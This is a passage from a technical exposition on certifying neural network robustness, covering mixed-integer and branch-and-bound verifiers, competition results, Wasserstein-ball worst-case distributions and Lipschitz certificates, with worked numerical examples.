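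The same difficulty affects the controller, because proving that the car never brakes on an empty road would require computing the maximum of π. The difficulty also affects classifiers with ten classes whose scores are min-max functions, because the margin subtracts one score from another. Anderson and colleagues leave models with several outputs to future work.

### One binary variable per unstable neuron

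Other exact methods start from the ReLU network itself. They rely on many neurons staying either on or off throughout a small attack set. The undecided neurons, whose input can change sign, are also called unstable. In the running example, three of the six hidden neurons are unstable on the interval from −1.5 to 1: ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(−x − 1) and ReLU(g₁ − g₂). ReLU(x − 1) outputs zero throughout because its input is never positive, and the other two neurons pass on their inputs unchanged because those inputs are never negative.

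*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* uses this to write verification as a linear program with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Let z be the input of an unstable neuron, y its output, and l and u proven bounds on z, with l < 0 < u. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s), with s equal to 0 or 1.

If s is 1, the second and fourth constraints give y = z. If s is 0, the first and third give y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Stable neurons need no binary variable because they are affine on the attack set.

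The bounds l and u determine how many binary variables the program contains. The verifier first computes them by interval arithmetic, which is fast but crude. It then solves linear programs for tighter bounds only for neurons that still look unstable. In a test on a digit classifier trained for robustness, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the average time per image was 3.5 seconds. The solver explored fewer than two nodes of its search tree on average, and the median was zero. When the team computed the bounds for all valid images instead of only those in the attack set, the averages rose to 58 seconds and 650 nodes.

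With these improvements the verifier could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude more than earlier complete verifiers, under a limit of 1,200 seconds per input. For one digit classifier at radius 0.1, it found adversarial examples for 4.38 per cent of the test images and proved that the rest had none. A network's total size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The number of unstable neurons matters more, and it depends on the training method and the attack radius as well as the architecture.

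### Why bounds without branching stay loose

If s may take any value between 0 and 1, the mixed-integer program becomes a linear program. Eliminating s leaves

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the plane of z and y, these inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u, so no convex relaxation of this neuron alone can be tighter.

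The triangle can still give a loose bound with only one unstable neuron. Consider the smaller of two inputs v and w, each between 0 and 1:

min{v, w} = v − ReLU(v − w).

The true minimum is 0. The neuron's input v − w lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle allows an output of up to (v − w + 1)/2. The relaxed minimum is therefore the minimum of (v + w − 1)/2, which is −½, attained at v = w = 0. At that point the neuron's input and true output are both 0, but the triangle allows an output of ½.

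Rewriting the network does not necessarily help. The same function can be written as (v + w − |v − w|)/2, with two neurons computing the absolute value. Their two triangles together allow |v − w| to be as large as 1, which again gives −½.

The errors can also add up. The sum of 100 such minima, each over its own pair of inputs, has a true minimum of 0, but the relaxation gives −50. In deep networks, loose bounds on one layer widen the intervals for the next, which makes the triangles larger. This explains why the gap hardly narrowed for Salman and colleagues, whose best relaxation treated every neuron separately.

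A relaxation that considers several variables together can be tighter. Since v and w are never negative, ReLU(v − w) is at most v. Adding this inequality to the linear program raises the bound from −½ to 0. Such inequalities are called cutting planes. Every real pass through the network satisfies them, but they remove some of the false solutions that the relaxation allows. There can be very many cutting planes, and the difficulty is finding the useful ones.

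### Branch and bound

Another way to close the gap is to consider the two states of an unstable neuron separately. The network in the example outputs w if v ≥ w and v if v ≤ w. Each case is linear and has a minimum of 0.

Branch and bound first computes a lower bound for the whole attack set. If the bound is not negative, the network is robust. Otherwise, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, creates two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and computes a bound for each. It discards any subproblem whose bound is not negative and splits the others again. The search ends when it finds an attack or when no subproblems remain. Once a subproblem has no unstable neurons, the network is affine there and a linear program gives the exact answer.

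With k unstable neurons there can be 2^k final subproblems, and sometimes the basic method has to solve all of them. In the sum of 100 minima, each unsplit neuron lowers the bound by ½, so to prove any bound above −½ the search must split all 100 neurons in every branch, which produces 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Applying the single cutting plane above to each pair proves the exact minimum without any splitting.

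Most current verifiers use linear bound propagation instead of solving a linear program for every subproblem. This method works backwards from the output and replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line, which lies above the ReLU if the neuron lowers the output and below it if the neuron raises it. The result is an affine function of the input that never exceeds g on the attack set. Its minimum on a norm ball follows from the same formula as in the dual of the min-max program. For min{v, w}, the affine function is (v + w − 1)/2. It is 0 at the centre (½, ½), and subtracting the radius ½ times the gradient's dual norm, 1, gives −½, the same bound as the triangle.

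The name α,β-CROWN refers to two sets of adjustable numbers in these bounds. A line below an unstable ReLU can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. Every choice gives a valid certificate, and the verifier looks for good choices by gradient ascent. The numbers β account for the splits. Suppose a subproblem contains only inputs for which a first-layer neuron's input z(x) is at least zero, and let ℓ(x) be an affine lower bound on g. For any β ≥ 0,

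g(x) ≥ ℓ(x) − βz(x)

throughout the subproblem. Although the right-hand side is lower than ℓ(x) wherever z(x) is positive, its minimum over the whole ball can be higher, because it rises where z(x) is negative. The verifier can then keep using the simple formula for a ball, even though the subproblem covers only part of it. These computations consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once.

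According to Kaulen and colleagues, the tool also adds cutting planes to tighten the bounds, and for smaller networks it can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver. Clip-and-Verify, introduced in 2025, removes parts of the input region that cannot contain a counterexample and then tightens the bounds on the neurons. On networks that certify the stability of a controller, it cut both the size of the problem and the total running time by more than half.

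The choice of neuron to split greatly affects the number of subproblems. Davis et al. (2026) studied lookahead, in which the verifier tries several splits before choosing one. Adding it to the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Marabou made both consistently faster. The trial splits can also produce facts about the network that the verifier can use later in the search.

A verifier can also split the attack set instead of the neuron states. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, proved that the error of the linear relaxation goes to zero as the parts shrink, and constructed a finite partition that makes the error exactly zero. Two of them later worked on the min-max method, which needs no such partition. Its m pieces are a list of convex cases fixed before certification begins, whereas branch and bound generates its cases during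 the search.

### What exact verifiers can handle now

The 2025 competition results indicate how far these methods scale. α,β-CROWN won, and Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools were converging on the same combination of branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks, where an instance counts as solved if the tool produced either a proof or a valid counterexample.

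| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
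| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |

In the regular track, which covers 16 of the 25 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95 per cent. Without the sentence classifiers, which make up a large part of that total, the share is 92 per cent. All 124 unsolved instances concern image classifiers. These percentages do not apply to randomly chosen images, because the organisers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks had removed the images that a simple bound could certify.

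ACAS Xu, the first benchmark in the table, is the closest to the braking experiment. Its networks have 300 neurons each and output turning advice for aircraft. Two other tools also solved all 186 instances, some of which had taken days or had not finished in earlier work. General-purpose verifiers can therefore handle ReLU controllers with a few inputs and a few hundred neurons, so a designer of such a controller has less need for the min-max form.

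A network with many parameters is not always hard to verify. On VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances, some of which allow changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but more than a third of their instances remained unsolved. They also contain operations that are not piecewise-linear, so they have no exact min-max form.

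NP-hardness alone does not make particular instances difficult. One benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. α,β-CROWN and two other verifiers solved all of them.

The competition still does not require a tool to prove its claim when it reports that a network is safe. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal. A min-max model has an advantage here because the weights θ_ij are already a complete proof, which for the digit classifier is only 225 numbers. A proof from branch and bound must include a valid bound for every subproblem the search discarded, so its length grows with the search.

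## Worst-case distributions under a limit on average movement

The verifiers described so far examine one input at a time, and changing one image does not affect how far the adversary may change the next. A transport budget limits only the average movement, so moving one input a long way leaves less of the budget for the others. For a data set with a single point, the budget is the limit on mean distance discussed earlier with the moment constraints.

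### The distance between two data distributions

Let x̂₁, …, x̂_N be the data points. The empirical distribution P̂ gives each of them probability 1/N. A transport plan turns P̂ into another distribution Q by specifying how much probability goes from each data point to each new location. If moving probability from x to x′ costs ‖x − x′‖^p per unit, for some order p ≥ 1, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

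W_p(P̂, Q) = ( lowest cost of any plan that turns P̂ into Q )^(1/p).

Since the probabilities sum to one, the cost of a plan is an average, and taking the root turns it back into a length. For example, let the data points be 0 and 1, and let Q put probability ½ on each of 1 and 2. One plan moves 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, and another leaves 1 in place and moves 0 to 2. With order 1, both plans have an average cost of 1. With order 2, the first plan's cost is still 1 but the second's is 2, because squaring gives long moves more weight. The distance is therefore 1 for both orders, but only the first plan achieves it for order 2.

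The ambiguity set is the Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, which contains every distribution Q on X with W_p(P̂, Q) ≤ ρ. The attack set X can now be the set of all valid inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, because the limit ρ keeps Q close to P̂.

Data for a classifier also have labels, and an adversary who could change the labels would not need to change the images. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, rule this out by making the transport cost of changing a label infinite. Each data point then keeps the margin function for its label. To keep the notation simple, we assume all data points have the same label and so share one margin function g.

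"Wasserstein distance" can also mean a distance between two single images, where each image is treated as a distribution of brightness and the distance measures how far brightness must travel from pixel to pixel. Shifting a bright dot by one pixel is a small change by this measure, but a very large one if distance means the largest change in any pixel. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) uses a related comparison between histograms that count how many pixels have each of 256 grey levels. In its example, a low-contrast copy of a photograph is at distance 30.7 from the original and 84.0 from a picture too dark to show much detail. When a transport budget applies to a data set, each whole image is instead a single point, and the distribution describes how often each image occurs.

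The same example shows a weakness of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative that compares two distributions' probabilities at each point and ignores how far apart the points are. By that measure, the dark picture is closer to the low-contrast copy (2.33) than the original is (5.05). A ball in this divergence would also be useless for finding adversarial examples, because every distribution in it puts all its probability on the original data points. The adversary could change how often each image occurs but could not create a new one.

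### What the order changes

The order p determines how far the adversary can move a small share of the probability. Moving a share s by a distance D and leaving the rest in place requires a radius of s^(1/p) D. With a radius of ρ, the adversary can therefore move one per cent of the probability by 100ρ if p = 1, 10ρ if p = 2, and about 3.2ρ if p = 4.

The distance of order infinity depends only on the longest move in the plan. Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that every distribution in its ball of radius ρ lies entirely within ρ of the data points. The adversary may still split a point's probability between several locations within ρ of it, but gains nothing by doing so, because the average margin at those locations can't be lower than the smallest margin among them. The lowest expected margin is therefore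 the average of N separate minima, one for each data point. The problem thus reduces to the pointwise attack, and finding each minimum is a certification problem of the kind treated in the earlier sections.

Birrell and Shen also describe the pointwise attack using a penalty that is zero for moves up to a distance δ and infinite for longer ones. They study softer versions too, in which a point may move farther than δ but incurs a finite penalty. In experiments they cite, training against these softer attacks made networks more robust.

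For any transport plan, Jensen's inequality implies that the pth root of the average pth power of the distance never falls as p rises. A distribution within ρ of the data at one order is therefore also within ρ at every lower order, so the ball of order infinity lies inside the ball of order 2, which lies inside the ball of order 1. The tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues uses this to bound the worst case for every order by the worst case for order 1. A certificate for order 1 also holds against attacks of every higher order with the same radius, and a pointwise attack, which moves each input by at most ρ, is allowed under every order.

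In much of the DRO literature, the ball protects against sampling error instead of an adversary. It is meant to contain the unknown distribution that produced the data, which may require a very large radius in high dimensions. For inputs with d coordinates, Kuhn and colleagues report that the order-1 distance between a distribution and its best approximation by N points can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/d). At that rate, halving this distance for images with 784 pixels would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many images. For an adversary, ρ is a fixed limit on how much the inputs may change, and more data does not reduce it. Birrell and Shen prove, under conditions on the loss and the class of models, that the minimum worst-case loss over the models around a sample still approaches the corresponding value for the true distribution as the sample grows.

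### The dual puts a price on movement

Let ℓ = −g be the loss, and let Q_k be the distribution that describes where the probability of the kth data point goes. The adversary's problem is to

maximise (1/N) Σ_k E_{Q_k}[ ℓ(x) ]
subject to (1/N) Σ_k E_{Q_k}[ ‖x − x̂_k‖^p ] ≤ ρ^p.

Both lines are linear in the distributions Q_k, and only the budget connects one data point to another. Now charge the adversary a price γ ≥ 0 for each unit of transport cost. A plan that stays within the budget has ρ^p minus its average cost at least zero, so

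expected loss ≤ expected loss + γ( ρ^p − average cost )
= γρ^p + (1/N) Σ_k E_{Q_k}[ ℓ(x) − γ‖x − x̂_k‖^p ]
≤ γρ^p + (1/N) Σ_k sup { ℓ(x) − γ‖x − x̂_k‖^p : x in X }.

The last step replaces an average by the largest value that could enter it. Every price therefore gives an upper bound on the expected loss, and the dual problem is to find the best one:

inf over γ ≥ 0 of γρ^p + (1/N) Σ_k sup { ℓ(x) − γ‖x − x̂_k‖^p : x in X }.

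In terms of the margin, the dual maximises

(1/N) Σ_k min { g(x) + γ‖x − x̂_k‖^p : x in X } − γρ^p.

The search over distributions is now a search over one number and N searches over inputs. Each search over inputs resembles the certification problem, but with a penalty on distance instead of a hard limit. It is still nonconvex for a general network. To bound the loss, one must solve it exactly or bound its supremum from above, because a local search can miss the supremum and the result may then be too low.

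The smallest of these upper bounds equals the adversary's optimum. To see why, suppose that X is closed and bounded and ℓ is continuous. As the penalty on movement rises, the best destinations move closer to the data. Suppose first that the optimal penalty is positive. Then the average p-th power of the distance moved is at least ρ^p for some choice of best destinations and at most ρ^p for another, since otherwise a slightly different penalty would lower the bound. Some mixture of the two choices therefore has an average of exactly ρ^p. For this mixture, every inequality in the derivation becomes an equality, so it attains the bound. If the optimal penalty is zero, the adversary can move all the data to inputs with the highest possible loss without exceeding the limit.

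Gao and Kleywegt build worst-case distributions in this way in their proof, which also covers unbounded sets. The proof applies to any order p ≥ 1 and to any reference distribution with a finite pth moment, not only to finite data sets. It requires a positive radius and a loss that grows no faster than the pth power of the distance, which is always true on a bounded set. The loss must also be upper semicontinuous, meaning that it never jumps upwards as one moves away from a point.

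The growth condition becomes essential when the radius is zero. Suppose the loss is x² on the real line, the only data point is 0, and the order is 1. Only the original distribution is allowed, and its loss is 0. But x² − γ|x| is unbounded above for every γ ≥ 0, so the dual value is infinite.

In *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016), Blanchet and Murthy proved duality for more general costs. Kuhn and colleagues describe the result as requiring a cost that is nonnegative, lower semicontinuous, and zero exactly when nothing moves. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) uses costs that may be asymmetric or infinite. An infinite cost can keep part of the input fixed. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the duality to an adversary with several costs, each with its own budget.

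### One extra atom

The dual gives the value of the worst case, but an attacker also needs a distribution that attains it. *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls* (Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2020) gives conditions that one can check directly from the loss. The worst-case expected loss is finite exactly when some constant c satisfies ℓ(x) ≤ c(1 + ‖x‖^p) for all x. Some distribution attains this worst case if the same inequality holds with a power smaller than p. If X is closed and bounded, a worst-case distribution exists.

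The margin of a ReLU network grows at most linearly, so a worst-case distribution exists for any order above 1, even on an unbounded set. With order 1, a worst-case distribution may not exist, because the adversary may keep gaining by moving a smaller and smaller share of the probability further and further away.

When these conditions hold and the data set has N points, the adversary needs at most N + 1 atoms. Yue and colleagues derive this from the same property of linear programs that limited the number of atoms under moment constraints. N constraints fix the probability leaving each data point and one more sets the budget, so the adversary needs to send probability between at most N + 1 pairs of a data point and a destination. Every data point needs at least one destination, so at most one data point has its probability split between two.

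According to Yue and colleagues, the first result of this type, by Wozabal, allowed N + 3 atoms, and Owhadi and Scovel reduced the number to N + 2. Gao and Kleywegt then obtained N + 1, and Yue and colleagues gave a shorter proof. Some losses require N + 1 atoms, but N are enough if the loss is concave, because the adversary can then replace the two parts of a split point by their mean without lowering the expected loss or increasing the average movement.

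The theorem does not require a min-max form, so it also covers deep ReLU networks. For a test set of 10,000 images, some worst-case distribution consists of one version of each of 9,999 images and at most two versions of the remaining one. Limiting that image to one version would barely weaken the adversary, because giving all its weight to the version nearer the original does not increase the average movement and lowers the expected loss by at most 1/10,000 of the range of the loss on X. The main difference from a pointwise attack is therefore that the adversary can move some images further than others.

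The small number of atoms also explains why the problem can be tractable. Kuhn and colleagues report that computing the Wasserstein distance between the uniform distribution on a cube and a distribution with two atoms is #P-hard, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. Even checking whether a given distribution lies in the ball can therefore be intractable. The adversary avoids this by considering only distributions with a few atoms and tracking which data point each atom came from.

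### An exact program for min-max networks

If the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions, a convex program finds the locations of the atoms. The loss −g of a min-max network has this form. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derived such a program for order 1 in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), Kuhn and colleagues stated it for every order, and Zhen and colleagues extended it to general transport costs.

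The merging argument for a single input works here too, because replacing several locations by their mean does not raise the transport cost either: ‖x − x̂_k‖^p is convex in x. Each data point therefore needs at most one atom per piece. Let λ_ki be the share of data point k that goes to its atom for piece i, and let d_ki be the displacement of that atom multiplied by λ_ki. The program is

minimise (1/N) Σ_k Σ_i λ_ki g_i( x̂_k + d_ki/λ_ki ) subject to

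λ_k1 + … + λ_km = 1 and λ_ki ≥ 0 for every k and i,
x̂_k + d_ki/λ_ki in X for every k and i,
(1/N) Σ_k Σ_i λ_ki ‖d_ki/λ_ki‖^p ≤ ρ^p.

The objective and the last constraint contain perspectives of convex functions, so the program is convex if X is convex. When X is bounded, the program's solution gives the exact worst-case distribution, which places probability λ_ki/N on the point x̂_k + d_ki/λ_ki for each positive λ_ki.

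With order 1, the scaling cancels in the budget constraint, which becomes

(1/N) Σ_k Σ_i ‖d_ki‖ ≤ ρ.

If the norm is the largest absolute coordinate and X is a box, the program is linear. With order infinity, the budget becomes the separate constraints ‖d_ki‖ ≤ ρλ_ki, which keep every atom within ρ of its data point. The program then splits into one problem per data point, and each problem splits into one convex program per piece.

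For any finite order, the shared budget prevents this split, and the program can become large. With 1,000 images of 784 pixels and 15 pieces, it has nearly 12 million variables. The dual offers a way around this. For a fixed price γ, one solves

minimise g_i(x) + γ‖x − x̂_k‖^p over x in X

separately for every data point and every piece, and keeps the lowest value for each data point. That takes 15,000 small convex programs, which can run in parallel. The average of the lowest values minus γρ^p is a valid lower bound on the expected margin, and it is a concave function of the single number γ, so a one-dimensional search finds the best price. For a single worst-case input, a list of separate programs made the search over distributions unnecessary. With a shared budget, the separate programs still do most of the work, but they need a common price, which comes from the duality theorem.

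The exact method has the same restriction on labels as the digit experiment. For images of an 8, the margin is −g, and writing −g as a minimum of convex pieces can require n^m pieces. With 15 pieces of 15 functions each, that is about 4 × 10¹⁷ pieces.

### The running example with a budget

Take the running example with a single data point at −0.25, where the margin is 1.25. Let the attack set be the interval from −1.5 to 1 and the radius ρ be 0.5. The margin falls to 0.5 at −1 and to −0.25 at 1, but both points are farther than ρ from the data point.

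With order 1, the adversary can still reach x = 1 with part of the probability. The move has length 1.25, so the budget covers a share of 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The other 60 per cent stays in place, and the expected margin is

0.6 · 1.25 + 0.4 · (−0.25) = 0.65.

A price of γ = 1.2 proves that this is optimal. It makes staying at −0.25 and moving to 1 equally good, because −0.25 + 1.2 · 1.25 = 1.25. Everywhere on the interval,

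g(x) ≥ 1.25 − 1.2|x + 0.25|.

The right-hand side is a tent with its peak at the data point. It touches g only at −0.25 and 1, the two atoms. Since the average distance is at most 0.5, the expected margin is at least 1.25 − 1.2 · 0.5 = 0.65. The optimum needs two atoms for one data point, because a single atom could move by at most 0.5, which would lower the margin only to 0.75.

With order 2, the average squared distance may be at most 0.25. Moving probability to x = 1 adds 1.5625 per unit to this average, so only a share of 0.16 can move there, which would leave the expected margin at 1.01. Moving everything to −0.75 lowers the expected margin further, to 0.75. Taking γ = 1 proves that this is optimal. On the interval, g(x) + (x + 0.25)² is at least 1, with equality at −0.75, so the expected margin is at least 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

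With order infinity, all the probability must stay between −0.75 and 0.25, where the smallest margin is again 0.75, at −0.75. So the adversary causes errors on 40 per cent of the probability with order 1, and none with order 2 or infinity.

### Spending the budget on errors

An adversary who minimises the expected margin may use the budget to make correct answers slightly less certain, as happens with order 2. To cause as many errors as possible, the adversary should instead use a loss that is 1 where the margin is at most zero and 0 elsewhere.

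For this loss, the adversary needs to know only one number about each data point, its distance r_k to the nearest input in X with a margin of at most zero. Moving probability to a place without an error uses up budget for nothing, and moving it past the nearest error wastes the extra distance. Each bit of probability therefore either stays in place or goes to the nearest error. If s_k is the share of data point k that moves, the problem is to

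maximise (1/N)( s₁ + … + s_N )
subject to (1/N)( s₁r₁^p + … + s_N r_N^p ) ≤ ρ^p and 0 ≤ s_k ≤ 1 for every k.

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a container of limited capacity with items that can be cut. All the items have the same value here, so the best choice is to take the smallest first, which means moving the nearest points first. Any movement used on a distant point would cause more errors if it were used on a nearer point that was still partly in place. At most one data point ends up split. Gao and Kleywegt describe the same greedy rule for the probability of leaving an open set, and prove that the worst-case probability is the same whether or not the set includes its boundary.

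Suppose that four data points are at distances 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 from their nearest errors, and that the radius is 0.3. With order 1, the total budget for the four points is 1.2. The two nearest points use 0.7, and the remaining 0.5 pays for half of the third. The error rate is 2.5/4, or 62.5 per cent. A pointwise attack of radius 0.3 reaches only the nearest point, for an error rate of 25 per cent. Intermediate orders lie between these values:

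| Order | Total budget, 4 · 0.3^p | Points moved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2.07 | 51.8% |
| 4 | 0.0324 | 1.49 | 37.3% |
| Infinity | none shared | 1 | 25% |

The dual confirms the figure for order 1. For any price γ, the error rate is at most

γρ^p + (1/N) Σ_k max{ 0, 1 − γr_k^p }.

With a penalty of 1 per unit of movement, the gain from moving the third point equals the penalty for moving it, and the bound is 0.3 + (0.8 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.625.

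For the running example with ρ = 0.5, the nearest error is at 0.875, a distance of 1.125 from the data point. The highest error rate with order 1 is therefore 0.5/1.125, or 44.4 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the distribution that minimises the expected margin. With order 2 it is 0.25/1.265625, or 19.8 per cent, compared with zero for the distribution that minimises the expected margin, and with order infinity it is zero.

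Counting errors saves computation because the distances r_k do not depend on the order or the radius. One can compute them once and then obtain the worst-case error rate for every budget by sorting them. For a min-max network and a box-shaped X, computing each distance in the largest-coordinate norm takes one linear program per piece. The calculation also works for any other network whose distances are available, including a ReLU network for which a complete verifier narrows down the distance by binary search.

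When the exact distances r_k are unknown, bounds on them still give bounds on the worst-case error rate. Certified radii are lower bounds on the r_k, so using them makes the adversary look stronger and gives an upper bound on the error rate. If a verifier had certified only the radii 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5 for the four points above, the bound for order 1 would be 68.75 per cent. The distances at which an attack succeeded are upper bounds on the r_k, so they give a lower bound on the worst-case error rate.

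Low orders have a drawback for images. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and distance means the largest change in any pixel, no two images are more than 1 apart. With order 1 and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can then replace 10 per cent of the images with any others and keep the labels. Replacing a 3 with a clear 8 counts as an error, so every classifier that recognises both digits has a worst-case error rate of at least 10 per cent on the 3s, regardless of its sensitivity to small changes. With order 2 and the same radius, the minimum is 1 per cent, and with order p and radius ρ it is ρ^p.

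One remedy is to also limit how far each point may move, by making the cost infinite beyond a distance δ. This cost is still lower semicontinuous, so the duality theorem still applies, and the program for min-max networks gains only the convex constraints ‖d_ki‖ ≤ δλ_ki. In the example with four points, if no point may move by more than 0.6, an adversary with order 1 and a radius of 0.3 can reach only the two nearest points and cannot use the rest of the budget, so the error rate falls from 62.5 to 50 per cent.

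## How tight the bounds are for deep ReLU networks

The exact program for the worst-case distribution has an atom for each pair of a data point and a linear piece of the network, and a deep network can have too many pieces to list. The usual alternative is an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. The simplest bound depends on the network only through the maximum rate at which its loss can change with the input (the Lipschitz constant).

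### One constant for the whole network

A loss ℓ is Lipschitz on X with constant L if

|ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in X.

From here on, L is the smallest such constant. For a piecewise-linear loss on a convex set with interior points, L is the largest dual norm of the loss's slopes inside the set.

Moving probability from a data point to a new location raises its loss by at most L times the distance. If the average distance is at most ρ, it follows that

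worst-case expected loss ≤ (1/N) Σ_k ℓ(x̂_k) + Lρ.

The order-1 dual gives the same result. When γ = L, moving a point raises the loss by at most γ times the distance moved, so each supremum in the dual equals ℓ(x̂_k). DRO papers call this bound a Lipschitz certificate. Like any order-1 certificate, it also holds for every higher order.

In the running example, the slopes of g are −1, 1, −2, 2 and 1, so L is 2. For the data point −0.25 and ρ = 0.5, the certificate guarantees an expected margin of at least 1.25 − 2 · 0.5 = 0.25. The exact values were 0.65 with order 1 and 0.75 with order 2.

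Finding L also takes work. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a quick upper bound, since a ReLU never enlarges a difference between two inputs. In the largest-coordinate norm, the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The three matrices of the running example have norms 1, 6 and 2, so the product is 12, six times the true constant. With ρ = 0.5, this guarantees only that the expected margin is at least −4.75, although g is never below −0.25. The product is too high partly because it allows for both ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(−x − 1) responding to the same small change, when at most one of them is ever active.

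### Less and less probability, further and further away

For some losses the Lipschitz certificate is exact. Take ℓ(x) = ReLU(x − 1) on the whole real line, with a single data point at 0 and ρ = 0.1. The loss at the data point is 0 and L is 1, so the certificate is 0.1. With order 1, an adversary can move a share 0.1/D of the probability to a point D > 1, which gives an expected loss of

0.1 (D − 1)/D.

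The expected loss is 0.09 for D = 10, 0.099 for D = 100 and 0.0999 for D = 1,000. The supremum is 0.1, but no distribution attains it. The loss at any x other than 0 is less than |x|, so an expected loss of 0.1 would need an average movement of more than 0.1.

The same construction works for every convex loss with a finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded input space ℝᵈ. For any small δ > 0, there is a point x₀ and a direction u of length one in which the loss rises at a rate of at least L − δ. The slope of a convex function along a line never falls, so

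ℓ(x₀ + tu) ≥ ℓ(x₀) + (L − δ)t for every t ≥ 0.

Move a share ρ/D of the total probability from some data point to x₀ + tu, where D is the distance between them. As t grows, the distance from the data point to x₀ becomes negligible relative to t, so t/D approaches 1 and the gain approaches at least (L − δ)ρ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the supremum equals the Lipschitz certificate. Linear classifiers with the logistic loss fall into this class, but the loss of a deep network is rarely convex in its input.

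Order 1 is essential here, because higher orders penalise long moves too heavily. With order 2, the adversary in the example does best by moving a share of 0.0025 to x = 2, which gives an expected loss of 0.0025, one fortieth of the certificate.

### Pixels between 0 and 1

Because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the adversary cannot move a data point arbitrarily far. The adversary's gain per unit of movement is the slope of the chord from the data point to its destination, and a short steep stretch near the edge of the allowed range may hardly affect that slope.

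Suppose an image has a single pixel, with value 0.2, and the loss is ReLU(10x − 9). This loss is convex with L = 10, so for ρ = 0.1 the certificate is 1. No valid input has a loss above 1, so the certificate adds no information. The best attack with order 1 moves one eighth of the probability from 0.2 to 1, the largest valid value, for an expected loss of 0.125. If pixel values could grow without limit, the supremum would be 1, so the eightfold gap between the certificate and the best attack is due entirely to the pixel range.

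On a closed and bounded set, a worst-case distribution exists. The Lipschitz certificate can still be exact there, but only if the loss rises at the maximum rate all the way from some data points to where that distribution moves them.

### Bounds from the cells of a ReLU network

In earlier versions of *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) used the piecewise-linear structure of ReLU networks to bound the order-1 worst case from both sides. In the original abstract, they claimed an "exact tractable characterization" of the problem. They dropped this claim from the abstract of the third version, which has a new title and different theorems, about classification errors.

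An activation mask D records which hidden neurons are on. The inputs with the same mask form a polyhedron called a cell. On each cell the class scores are affine functions of the input, and the Jacobian J_D is the matrix whose rows hold their slopes. Suppose the r-norm measures distances between inputs, and let s be the dual exponent, so that 1/r + 1/s = 1. The upper constant is

U = 2^(1/r) · max over D of ‖J_D‖_{r→s},

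where ‖J‖_{r→s} is the largest s-norm of Ju over all directions u of length one.

The proof that U is a valid Lipschitz constant for the loss has two steps. First, the cross-entropy loss changes by at most 2^(1/r) times the s-norm of the change in the scores, and so does the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one. The factor 2^(1/r) is the r-norm of a vector with one entry 1, one entry −1 and zeros elsewhere. Second, the s-norm of the change in the scores is at most the largest ‖J_D‖_{r→s} times the distance between the inputs. This step relies on Jordan and Dimakis (2020), *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*.

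The lower constant V comes from unbounded cells. It depends on the unit directions u that can be followed forever from any point of a cell without leaving it, even if u is changed slightly. V is the supremum of the rates at which a wrong class's score gains on the correct class's score along u, taken over all such cells and directions and all labels in the data. To prove that the worst-case loss is at least the average loss plus Vρ, Le and colleagues move only a fraction of one data point's probability mass, sending it far out along u. As with convex losses, this fraction shrinks as the distance grows.

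One-dimensional examples show where the true rate can lie between the two constants. Each network in the table has two scores, plus and minus half the margin, so U equals L. The true rate is the increase in worst-case expected loss per unit of ρ, for small budgets of order 1 on the whole real line.

| Loss | Data point | V | True rate | U = L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
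| ReLU(x − 1) − ½ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| −ReLU(x) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −g in the running example | −0.25 | −1 | 1.2 | 2 |

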